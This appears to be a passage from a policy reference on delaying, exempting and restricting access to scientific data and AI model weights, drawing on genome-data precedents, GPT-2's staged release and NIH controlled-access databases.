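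The International HapMap Project, which began in 2002 to map common patterns of variation in human DNA, used a contract instead. Its managers worried more about patents than about credit. KEI (2025), a briefing note by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, reproduces parts of the licence that users had to accept before searching the database. They could use the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, but could not patent the variants or patent uses of them in a way that restricted other people.

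Users could also share the data only with people who had accepted the same licence. They could not print an individual's genotype in a paper, because readers would not have agreed to the terms. According to an account quoted by KEI, the licence made the data harder to distribute, but many participants thought it had achieved its aim by the time the project stopped requiring registration.

The NIH included a publication embargo in its 2007 policy on genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to disease. Approved researchers could analyse a deposited dataset immediately but could not submit their results for publication until the depositors' exclusive period ended, up to 12 months after the data became available. In 2009 a team at Yale retracted a paper on the genetics of addiction because it had come out while the data were still under embargo.

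The NIH's 2014 policy replaced this arrangement with a hold on data release of up to six months, after which anyone with access to the data could publish. A hold is easier to enforce, since nobody can analyse data they have not seen. But it also stops other researchers from starting work.

A use embargo works, to the extent it does, because breaches are public. A paper that breaks the embargo carries its authors' names, and they will want to publish again. Someone who uses an AI model to attack a computer network does not identify themselves, so a licence that let people download weights but forbade harmful uses for the first year would not restrain people who intended harm.

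### Whom a delay protects

Holds and most use embargoes protected the depositor's credit, and the HapMap licence protected the openness of the data. Developers who stage a release say they do it to protect third parties, such as people whose computers a capable model could help attack. This difference in purpose changes what has to happen before the delay can end.

An archive can end a hold on data at a fixed date because the hold only protects the author's lead over rivals. After a year the author has either written the next paper or had a fair chance to, so nobody needs to check anything before the data is released. A fixed date is a weak reason to publish a model's weights, because the model is as capable at the end of the delay as at the start. Releasing it is safer only if somebody has meanwhile repaired the software it could attack, built better defences or found that the original fear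 was exaggerated.

A depositor could also give up a hold, because it existed for the depositor's benefit. The people protected by a staged release cannot waive the delay. The developer decides for them, and it has a commercial interest in waiting because it can sell hosted access while the weights stay private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a delay is meant for safety or for a commercial head start. It can be meant for both, as was the six-month wait for AlphaFold 3's code.

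### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented early attempt to protect third parties by delaying a model's release. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media. The company had trained four versions, which differed in their number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the weights). It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

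*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI meant to learn from each version of GPT-2 before releasing a larger one, and to give others time to adapt. In May it published sample outputs from all four versions so that outsiders could train software to recognise machine-written text. It also monitored online forums whose members had a history of spreading disinformation. Some members discussed misusing GPT-2, but most of the talk followed press coverage and had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone was turning these ideas into working code, but it could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

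The low level of misuse could equally mean that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI sensibly treated it as a reason to release the next version, but it is not evidence that nine months of staged release prevented any harm.

Outsiders copied the model in the meantime. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated it but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that this was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the withheld versions using what OpenAI had already described and released. OpenAI had chosen the delay without knowing how soon others would build such a model, and it largely failed to find out how far the replications had got.

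OpenAI also gave four research groups early access to study the larger versions. Its standard terms required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. This was in effect a use embargo that protected third parties. Like the NIH's embargo, it was enforceable because it bound researchers who published under their own names.

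### A fixed date or a test of evidence

On launch day, Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* set a fixed date for releasing the model's weights. The same day, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already removed hacking material from the training data. Moonshot therefore did not need the twelve days between launch and release to make the model safer, at least against hacking.

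Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, objected that nobody outside the company could check its test results until it released the weights. This is slightly overstated, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored the hosted model on launch day. But outsiders with only hosted access could not easily train away the model's refusals and test the resulting model, which is the version a malicious user would run.

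Thinking Machines, an American AI company led by Mira Murati, proposes using evidence to decide when to widen access. Murati was at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes. The company set out its approach on 31 July in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Before each step, it would ask whether the model is safe and whether the people and organisations around it are ready.

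Under Thinking Machines' approach, defenders of computer systems might get hosted access first, so that they could find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's machines to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. These stages are not a fixed sequence, and a model need not reach the last one. The company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and might later release a model it had once held back. It also warns against moving too slowly, because what defenders learn from an old model soon loses its value.

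The proposal fits the purpose of staged release better than a calendar date does, but it can't yet be enforced as a rule. It doesn't specify what evidence would justify the next stage, how much uncertainty is acceptable, what should stop a release from progressing or how to measure whether defences are ready, so two developers could follow it honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

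The company's next model also shows how easily a release can become tied to a date again. On 5 November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) offered hosted access and said that the company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. The company could still have postponed the release if the testers had found something serious. But it had announced the timing before they finished, and customers would have begun to plan around it.

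### How long a delay keeps a capability scarce

The calculation that follows is this reference's own. Let H be the length of the delay and R the replacement time, both counted from the day the hosted model becomes available. Withholding the weights keeps a capability scarce until the developer publishes them or somebody else publishes an equivalent model, whichever happens first. If P is the period of protection, then at most

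P = min(H, R)

| Case | H | R | P | Delay after a replacement exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month hold, general capability | 12 months | About 3 months | About 3 months | About 9 months |
| 12-month hold, cybersecurity | 12 months | 6–7 months | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |
| GPT-2, largest version | 9 months | About 6 months | About 6 months | About 3 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 days | More than 41 days | 12 days | None |
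| Inkling 2 Small, as planned | About a week | None | None | About a week |

The replacement times in the first two rows are estimates by Raschka and Epoch AI of the gap between closed and open models. A one-year hold on a general-purpose model would protect people for only about three months, but outside researchers would wait the full year for the weights. For cybersecurity, the hold would protect people for a little over six months. That period may be shorter still, because the AI Security Institute estimated a gap of only four to seven months for cyber skills.

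The group at Brown published its own version of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model, so the last three months of OpenAI's delay added little. By contrast, Raschka had found no better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, 41 days after its launch, so Moonshot could have kept the capability scarce for longer by waiting longer. A developer about to publish the strongest open model is the most able to extend the protection, but it usually also has the strongest commercial reason not to wait.

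Inkling 2 Small had almost no replacement time. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, which implies that people could already download a Chinese model that scored at least as high. A delay could still be worthwhile to check whether the new model was unusually easy to misuse in a way that a general score would miss.

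The result also depends on which developers must wait. Suppose every developer must withhold its weights for H months after launch, and the next comparable model launches T months after the first. The earliest replacement then arrives after T + H months, which is longer than H, so the delay has its full effect. If even one capable developer is exempt, the time to the earliest replacement, R, can fall to T.

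### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures how long a capability stays scarce but omits what defenders do in that time. If software companies can use the hosted model during the delay, they can search their own products for flaws, and any they repair will stay repaired after the weights are released. A three-month delay in which defenders use the model could be more useful than a year in which they have no access. Giving the model to a government first, as the American framework does, helps in the same way only if officials report the flaws they find to the people who can fix them.

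Defenders may also need money and better tools. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models. One suggested topic was whether fine-tuning can make a model better at defense while barely improving its skill at attack. If it can, defenders would benefit more from a delay of any length.

Nobody knows R in advance, and planning around its average overestimates how long a delay protects. If an equivalent model is equally likely to appear after one month or after eleven, R averages six months. A six-month delay would then protect for one month in the first case and six in the second, an average of three and a half months. Setting R to its average in the formula gives six months instead.

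A leak would end the protection at once, as happened with Stable Diffusion. Even while the weights are private, users can misuse the hosted model or train rival models on its answers, which would shorten R. The formula also counts every month of scarcity equally, although a month matters far more just before an election or while a serious flaw in common software is unrepaired.

### Starting and ending the clock

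A delay needs a starting point that an outsider can verify. The 1989 policy used the date of publication, which was never in doubt. The Protein Structure Initiative, a large NIGMS-funded programme to solve structures in bulk, needed an earlier starting point because its centres might finish many structures without writing papers about them. NIGMS's *Policy on Release of Structures* required release within four weeks of completion and allowed no holds. But crystallographers had no agreed way to tell when a structure was complete. *but data release remains an open question* called the decision largely a matter of personal judgement, and John Norvell, who led the initiative, hoped to replace that judgement with numerical criteria.

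"Completion" would be just as awkward a starting point for AI. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, and a developer could always say that a model needed more work. The date when the public first gets hosted access is much easier to establish. If the delay ran from that date, it would never begin for a model that a company uses only in house, so a duty to file test evidence would need a different trigger.

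A delay should also end early once there is nothing left to protect, as a GenBank hold does when the sequence is published. A delay for model weights would end when the regulator finds that a model free to download is equally capable, including in the areas of misuse that prompted the delay.

On present estimates, a reasonable starting point would be a delay of about six months from the first public hosted access, which is close to the replacement time for cyber skills. Defenders should have access throughout, and the regulator should review the test evidence before the six months end. To extend the delay, the regulator should have to name the unfinished defensive work and say how much longer it will take.

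## Deciding when a company may be exempted

Unlike a waiting period, which applies to everyone who deposits data, an exemption applies to a single author. That author is usually a company that won't share its data or code but has a result that a journal badly wants to publish. *Science* granted exemptions for two genomes in the early 2000s, and *Nature* granted one in 2024 for AlphaFold 3, a successor to the AI model trained on the Protein Data Bank.

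| | Celera's human genome (*Science*, 2001) | Syngenta's rice genome (*Science*, 2002) | AlphaFold 3 (*Nature*, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company withheld | A GenBank deposit, and the right to pass the data on or use them commercially | The same | Code and weights |
| What the journal got | The paper, data on the company's website and a copy in trust | The paper, and data on the company's website and on disc | The paper, a description of the algorithms and a website with a daily limit |
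| Who objected | Leaders of the public genome project and computational biologists | About 20 prominent scientists | One of the paper's reviewers and more than 1,000 other scientists |
| How it ended | The public project re-sequenced the genes by 2003, and Celera stopped selling its data in 2005 | Syngenta gave its data to the public rice project two months later | The company released code and weights for non-commercial use after six months |

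### Celera's human genome

In 2000, Celera wanted to sell access to its human genome sequence and also publish it in *Science*, which normally required authors to deposit sequences in GenBank. Competitors could then have copied and resold the data, because the US Supreme Court had ruled in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that copyright does not protect facts, however much work went into collecting them. According to Genome Biology (2000), Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, felt he had to find a way for Celera to publish or risk the data staying secret.

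The two sides announced terms in December 2000 and settled the details the following February. Celera kept the data on its own website, where academics could download a limited amount for free and publish or patent what they found. California Healthline's *Genome Data Will be Available Online* lists the other main conditions. Academics who wanted the whole genome on disc needed a senior university official to co-sign the request. Scientists at companies could see the data but not use them commercially. *Science* would hold a full copy in escrow, meaning it would keep the copy in trust and release it only under agreed conditions.

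Accounts of the download limit differ. Smaglik (2000) reported that academics could take up to one million bases without signing an agreement. *Japonica Rice*, a later legal study, gives the limit as one million bases a day, while California Healthline describes a weekly allowance. The note on data in Celera's paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), gives no figure. The difference hardly matters in practice. Anyone who wanted to study the whole genome had to sign, because downloading its 2.9 billion bases would have taken eight years at a million a day and more than fifty years at a million a week.

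*Science* said it would keep its copy "to insure that there will be no changes" in public access, according to BBC News' *Genome data access row* (2000). Kennedy promised to release the copy if Celera clearly tightened its terms. This safeguard protected only the access that Celera had already agreed to give. The terms reported in the press set no date for making the data public.

Computational biologists had the most to lose from the deal. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Smaglik that it was "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology". Someone studying one gene needs only a small stretch of sequence, but comparing thousands of genes requires the whole genome. Researchers who do this usually also want to combine the genome with other data and post the result, which Celera's ban on redistribution prevented. The National Research Council later called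 this "static" access, because readers could verify the paper but could not build freely on its data.

Celera had itself depended on combining data. According to its paper, the company added the public project's sequence to its own, and the public data supplied more than a third of the total coverage, which is the average number of times that machines had read each base.

Harold Varmus, a former NIH director who had advised *Science* on the terms, worried that academic authors would now ask to withhold data too. The leaders of the public project withdrew their genome paper from *Science* and published it in *Nature*. Access to the data may also have been harder to get than the terms suggested. In Sandwalk's *The 20th anniversary of the human genome sequence* (2021), a scientist recalls wanting to compare the two versions of a favourite gene but being unable to access Celera's.

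Celera's business of selling genome data did not last. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Pollack (2005) reported in *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* that the company was still losing money when it gave up the business. Celera promised to put 30 billion bases of human, mouse and rat sequence into public databases after 1 July 2005, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*.

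### Syngenta's rice genome

In an interview with Russo in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, Kennedy called the Celera case "an aberration" but would not rule out another. In April 2002, fourteen months after the Celera paper, *Science* published a draft genome of japonica rice from the Swiss agricultural company Syngenta, which also kept its data out of GenBank.

The terms closely followed Celera's. Academics who declared in writing that their research was not for profit could get the whole genome on disc. Others could download only 100,000 bases at a time from a genome of about 400 million, according to the Cambridge geneticist Michael Ashburner. Companies could check the paper's conclusions but needed a licence to sell anything based on the data.

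Kennedy (2002), in *The Importance of Rice*, defended the decision on the grounds that the public gained more from getting the sequence out of "trade-secret status" than it lost through the restrictions. He accepted that the sequence's absence from GenBank, where it would be easier to analyse and compare with others, would be a real disadvantage for computational biologists. But Syngenta had made it clear that it would not deposit the data at publication. Kennedy added that much of the benefit would go to plant breeders and poor farmers, who had no part in writing geneticists' rules.

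Ron Cantrell, who directed the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, welcomed the arrangement. But Kennedy overstated what the exemption achieved. The same issue of *Science* carried a draft genome of another rice subspecies, indica, which a Chinese-led team had deposited in GenBank. An international public project was already sequencing japonica, and Syngenta's spokesman expected a complete public version within about 18 months. The exemption therefore gave researchers restricted access to japonica data up to about 18 months early.

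The main protest came before publication, when the deal was still a rumour. Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) reprints a letter to the journal's editorial advisers with 20 signatures, though Brickley, in *A Scrap over Sequences, Take Two*, counts 19. The signers pointed to a sentence in *Science*'s instructions that let the editor-in-chief approve other databases "in selected cases". They warned that scientists with very prominent papers would exploit it, and noted that *Nature* required an accession number. Maynard Olson, a critic of daily release who had boycotted the first Bermuda meeting, also signed because he thought that authors owed readers the data once they published.

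The terms were also unclear and hard to enforce. Kennedy told *Genome Biology* that academics could commercialise patents based on the data, but Syngenta's spokesman thought the company's lawyers should check this. Kennedy admitted that *Science* had no system for monitoring compliance, and the spokesman conceded that the company would effectively be giving out the data on trust.

Syngenta agreed in May 2002 to share its data with the public project and completed the transfer on 7 June. Normile (2002) reported that the project's laboratories had to keep the data confidential at first but could use them to improve their own sequence. The laboratories released a high-quality public draft on 18 December. *Japonica Rice* calls Syngenta's change of mind a mystery and suggests that disappointing subscription sales may explain it. The protest may also have helped, though nobody has shown that it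 did.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without code or weights. Outsiders could use a free website for up to ten predictions a day, but could not enter new drug-like molecules, even though one of the paper's central claims was that the model could predict how such molecules fit together with proteins.

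Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. Reviewers instead received pseudocode, which describes each step of a program but does not run. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a protest letter by Wankowicz, Beltrao, Dunbrack and colleagues, estimated that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. *Nature* accepted the paper even though Dunbrack could not run the program, whereas *Science* had at least obtained enough data from Celera and Syngenta for readers to check their papers.

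Magdalena Skipper, the editor of *Nature*, said that the journal sometimes allowed authors to withhold code and considered biosecurity and ethics when deciding (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*). DeepMind gave a different reason, saying that the AlphaFold3 website balanced access for research against the company's commercial interests (*Nature* news story, quoted in Human Progress, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*). Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs.

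The editor and the company emphasised different reasons for the exemption, so outsiders could not tell what would have to change before it ended. A biosecurity risk would have required screening the model's users, whereas a short head start for the company would have been enough to address a commercial concern.

More than 500 scientists had signed the letter when the company promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The total later passed 1,000, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an essay in the magazine of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, argued that the company should have stuck to a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to share everything needed to reproduce the results.

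DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November 2024, as it had promised. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, and academics could request the weights. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) noted that they could expect approval in two or three days. *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (The Decoder, 2024) reported that the terms also barred commercial organisations from using the model's predictions. A scientist at a drug company still could not run the published model to test its claims.

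Meanwhile, *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024) reported in June that other researchers had set out to build fully open equivalents. A team at MIT published one, Boltz-1, in November 2024, with code and weights that companies could use too, and followed it with Boltz-2 in 2025. The replacement time was therefore about six months. By 2026 the field had capable open models, but companies were also keeping stronger ones private. That February, Isomorphic Labs described a new drug-design system in its own technical report and released neither the code nor the weights.

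### What Celera's restrictions cost later research

Critics of these exemptions said that restricted data would slow research. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured this slowdown in Celera's case. Her study covers 27,882 human genes. Celera sequenced 1,682 of them first and controlled their use by contract for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. For each gene, Williams looked at the scientific papers, known links to a trait or disease, and diagnostic tests that followed.

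Her simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in the same year, 2001. Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for the public genes. By 2009, laboratories used 3.0% of Celera's genes in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the public genes.

Part of this gap existed before Celera imposed any restrictions. The public project had targeted some genes of known medical importance first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this by counting the papers published about each gene between 1970 and 2000. She summarises the remaining reduction as 20 to 30%, but her adjusted estimates in this comparison range from about 12% for papers to 35% for tentative links with a trait, measured against the average gene.

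She also followed the same genes over time. While a gene was under Celera's contract, it had 0.11 fewer papers a year than would otherwise be expected, a shortfall equal to about 45% of the yearly average for all genes. Publication rose in the first year after the gene became public and stayed at the higher level. There was no brief rush of papers of the kind one would expect if scientists had already finished their work and were waiting for the restrictions to end.

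The third comparison is the most convincing because it uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers about a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year. But the genes that Celera had controlled for an extra year still had fewer known links to traits several years later. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction had permanently set back research on those genes by a full year.

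Celera formally left academics free to use its data, so some of the effect needs explaining. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students. Companies faced a harder problem because they usually negotiated a licence after spending money on research, which weakened their bargaining position. They also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which was developing its own products.

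The study does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. If competition from Celera made the public project finish sooner, research on all genes may have started earlier. Some scientists may also have switched to other genes, in which case the total amount of research fell by less than the figures suggest. Williams compares Celera's restrictions with full public release, whereas Kennedy's defence compared them with secrecy. Her results therefore show the harm the restrictions did, but not whether *Science* should have refused the paper.

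### Why the figure may not carry over to AI models

Withholding an AI model's weights would probably cause a loss smaller than 20 to 30 percent. A scientist studying a disease needs the particular genes involved in it, but a software company that cannot get one general-purpose model can often use another. Hosted access also lets customers build products at a published price, without negotiating a licence for each discovery. The exception is research on the withheld model itself, such as a study of why it deceives its users, because another model may not be an adequate substitute.

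Williams could also reasonably treat all later research as a benefit, because a new diagnostic test is nearly always welcome. Some uses of model weights, however, are harms that the developer withheld the weights to prevent, and a count of the papers and products built on open models would omit those harms.

The study would also be difficult to repeat for AI. Celera and the public project both used a method that broke DNA at random, so chance played a large part in which genes each sequenced first. But AI developers choose which models to withhold, often the most capable ones, so comparing withheld and published models would mostly measure how capable the models were.

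Two of her findings are still useful to someone drafting a rule. Unclear terms can deter people who have permission, so the terms of an exemption should be clear about what outsiders may do with whatever they receive. A short restriction can also have effects that outlast it, so a regulator should not assume that a year's exemption is harmless just because it ends.

### Is partial access better than secrecy?

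Kennedy's argument depends on what the company would have done if the journal had refused. Celera had good reasons to publish anyway. Its president, Craig Venter, had publicly promised to make the data available, and Kennedy remarked that its scientists were proud of their work. Celera's subscribers paid large sums although they knew the data would be public within two years. *Science* could probably have asked for a release date, since Celera would have had little left to sell after those two years.

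Syngenta and DeepMind also gave up more than they had first offered, Syngenta within two months and DeepMind within days of the protest. Their willingness to do so is easier to see in hindsight than it was for an editor deciding whether to publish a famous paper. Companies do sometimes carry out a threat to keep their work secret, as Isomorphic Labs' 2026 report shows.

Celera found a better compromise a month after the Syngenta paper. It published a comparison of the human genome with one mouse chromosome, deposited that chromosome's sequence in GenBank and kept selling the rest of the mouse genome. It needed no exemption because it had released all the data the paper's claims depended on.

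The National Research Council's *Different Interpretations of Existing Standards* (2003), part of the Academies report that grew out of the Celera dispute, sets out the fullest case against exemptions. The committee rejected the idea that partial access is better than none, reasoning that scientists must be able to search and recombine data to build on them. It admitted that some companies might stop publishing, but doubted that looser rules would lead companies to release much more data, because they would still keep their most valuable data secret. It also asked who would qualify for an exemption, since young scientists and people with expensive data could make similar pleas.

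The committee conceded that the long-term damage from exemptions was hard to prove, and the record is mixed. *Science* used its first exemption to justify the second, much as critics had predicted. But the deposition rule survived, and the dispute led the Academies to restate it more clearly. The larger risk seems to be exemptions that an editor can grant without fixed criteria. *Nature*'s policy on code allowed this kind of discretion in 2024, although the journal had looked stricter than *Science* in 2001.

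Partial access is therefore worth accepting when the company could realistically withhold its work altogether and outsiders get enough access to check its main claims. The rice exemption gave outsiders enough access, and perhaps the company could have withheld the work. The AlphaFold 3 exemption did not give outsiders enough access, so it failed this test regardless of what DeepMind would have done if *Nature* had refused.

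An AI regulator that controls access to a large market would have more bargaining power than a journal editor. A developer's threat to keep a model secret is more credible if it uses the model only internally, or if the regulator governs a small country whose customers the developer can do without.

### What an exemption clause for models should contain

A company may ask to be excused from a rule that requires developers to let outside testers examine a model fully, or from a public grant's requirement that they publish its weights. The regulator should consider each item separately, so that a good reason for withholding the weights does not also excuse the company from filing its test results. Any exemption should meet four conditions.

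A company seeking an exemption should explain publicly why it needs to withhold each item, and the regulator should say which reason it accepts. A commercial reason can justify a delay that gives the company a head start over competitors. A safety reason can justify keeping something from the public, but seldom from a qualified tester who is bound to secrecy. The safety argument is weak if the company already sells the same capability to the public.

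An exemption granted for commercial reasons should expire automatically. Six months is a reasonable starting point, since outsiders needed about that long to build an open equivalent of AlphaFold 3. An exemption granted for safety reasons should instead be reviewed on a set date, when the developer must justify it again with current evidence. Neither genome exemption had a published end date, and DeepMind announced one only after the protest.

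The regulator should choose an independent tester to run the model and confirm the developer's main claims before the exemption takes effect. DeepMind could have let Dunbrack run AlphaFold 3 on its own machines without sharing the code. The tester should also examine the reason for the exemption, particularly when the developer says that a model is too dangerous to share.

An independent body should hold a copy of what the company withholds, under a written agreement that specifies when the body may release it, to whom, and who decides. Genome Biology expected a legal fight if *Science* ever tried to release Celera's data, so the company should consent in advance to any release the agreement allows. The copy should also become available if the company closes or breaks its terms, though access to a dangerous model would be limited to the regulator's testers.

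Stolen model weights could give criminals a capability that nobody can take back, whereas Celera would have lost sales if someone had stolen the genome sequence from *Science*. For the most capable models, the developer could keep the weights on its own secure machines and give the independent body a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters it. The regulator could then confirm that the version it inspects later is the one its tester approved, although it would still depend on the developer not to delete the file.

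The decision should also rest with someone who gains nothing from granting the exemption. Kennedy and Skipper edited journals that compete for famous papers, and a government may be similarly tempted to favour a company that promises investment. Publishing every decision with its reasons would make such favours easier to spot and let the next applicant ask for the same terms.

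## Limiting access to approved users

Under controlled access, a database can release everything it holds, but only to approved users. Biologists adopted this approach for human genetic data because they had promised privacy to the people who gave their DNA. They use a looser version for influenza viruses because some countries would otherwise have shared very little. AI companies now do something similar when they limit a powerful model to vetted customers.

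### How pooled genetic data became a privacy risk

The NIH's main controlled-access database is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which stores studies linking people's DNA to their health. The agency's 2007 policy on such studies already had two tiers of access, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*. Researchers needed approval to see individual records, but anyone could download pooled results, such as how common each DNA variant was among a study's patients, because no figure described a single person.

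In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed in *PLoS Genetics* that pooled results could still give a person away. Their test requires a DNA profile of the person from some other source. For each variant it calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Here Y is the variant's frequency in the person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), P is its frequency in the general population and M is its frequency in the pool. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.30 in the population and 0.31 in the pool, and the person carries two copies, so Y is 1. D is then 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01, which means the person is slightly closer to the pool than to the population. A single variant is very weak evidence that the person is in the pool. But if they are, D tends to be slightly positive across all the variants, and the average over tens of thousands of them can show clearly that the person is in the pool. If everyone in the pool has the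 same disease, this also reveals that the person has it.

In August 2008, the NIH took pooled results off its public pages and put them behind approval. The attack was less practical than it first seemed, since the attacker must already have the target's DNA profile, and in 2018 the agency made most pooled results public again. A draft policy from NIH (2025) lists them as an example of data that typically need no access controls. The agency reacted within days to a newly discovered risk but took ten years to relax the restriction. A regulator that restricts an AI model after a similar discovery should set a date to review the decision.

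### Applying to dbGaP

NIH (2026) described the application process in a statement filed with the White House budget office. Researchers name any collaborators and their institution's head of information technology, choose datasets and explain the purpose of the research. They also promise not to sell the data, pass them on or try to identify anyone in them. An official with legal authority to bind the institution must then sign as well.

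A committee of federal employees checks the proposed research against the limits participants set when they gave consent, such as allowing only research on a particular disease. Approval lasts a year. The researcher must then either renew it, reporting any publications and security incidents, or close the project and certify that the data have been deleted. The NIH publishes the names of the people who apply.

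The NIH estimates that the form takes a researcher 45 minutes and the official another 30, but the wait for data is far longer. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a survey from 2014, found that 30 of 80 dbGaP users received their first data in under three months and another 30 in three to four. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, from 2019, gives an average of two to three months for a simple application and up to six for a complicated one. Both papers predate a new application system that the NIH is now introducing.

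Committee procedure probably explains some of the delay. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, an international survey of committee members, found that 37% of committees put every request before the full membership and 41% required a unanimous decision. Committee work was not in the job description of 71% of the members.

The committees approved around 78% of the about 47,200 requests made to the NIH's restricted databases in the 2023 financial year, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The NIH's own statement gives a total of only 4,430 requests a year through dbGaP. The two totals must be counts of different things, perhaps datasets in one case and applications in the other.

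Running dbGaP costs the government about $7.5 million a year, including $2.75 million for computers and software. Dividing the total by the NIH's smaller count of requests gives roughly $1,700 per request, though the total also covers taking in new data.

### What happens after approval

The NIH gave the auditors a list of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten involved only missing citations. In seven cases researchers had used the data outside their approved request, and another seven were security breaches, such as an intrusion into a server. Three involved access by unapproved people. The committees imposed penalties in eight cases, and often imposed none on researchers who reported the problem themselves and fixed it quickly.

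Forty violations are few for a system that handles thousands of requests a year, but the NIH learned of them from annual reports, the researchers themselves or whistleblowers. It did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or locked the server room, so GAO warned that it might be missing unreported violations.

A contract by itself can do little to keep shared data secure, as UK Biobank discovered in April 2026. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. In *A message to our participants*, Rory Collins told them that somebody had listed their data, with names and addresses removed, for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Three academic institutions had obtained the data legitimately and signed contracts to keep them secure. Alibaba took the listings down, reportedly before any sale.

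UK Biobank already required researchers to work on its own cloud platform, but according to its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the data on sale had been exported from that platform in breach of the researchers' agreement. The platform had let users export files, and UK Biobank had trusted them to export only results. UK Biobank suspended all access while it strictly limited the size of exported files, and began to monitor exports daily. It is also building software to distinguish results from participants' data. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that checking their exports by hand would require about 80 full-time staff.

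Copies downloaded before the platform existed were harder to deal with. Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, reported that UK Biobank would ask legitimate researchers to confirm that they had deleted old files. *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by the British privacy campaign group medConfidential, quotes the official report as saying that about 700 of roughly 1,500 institutions had failed to confirm this. Many of them may have deleted the data without replying, but UK Biobank cannot tell.

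Researchers who had done nothing wrong lost access too. In November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in stages, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions and more active monitoring. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) shows the reopening was still under way in December. Better initial checks might not have caught the three institutions, which had passed the existing ones. Inoue (2026) concludes more usefully in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight has to continue after approval, with records of what users do and an institution accountable for them.

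### Foreign users and models trained on the data

Until 2024 the NIH judged foreign applicants by the same criteria as American ones. Researchers in China and five other "countries of concern" made about 7% of requests in 2023, and the committees approved them at about the same rate as other requests. None of the 40 violations involved those countries. In April 2024 the NIH told its committees to reject new requests from those countries, partly because a few applicants' identities were doubtful and thorough checks took too much work.

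A year later NIH barred all institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela (*Implementation Update*, 2025). A spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that projects already under way there would end as well (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The rule is easy to apply, but it excludes honest researchers in those countries and doesn't stop careless researchers in approved countries.

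The NIH also tightened security for the users who remained. In October 2025, Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) reported that the university had paused access to dbGaP while it worked to meet a standard with 110 security controls. Smaller institutions may find that harder, and AMIA (2026), the American association for medical informatics, urged the NIH to avoid prescriptive standards that burden institutions with few resources.

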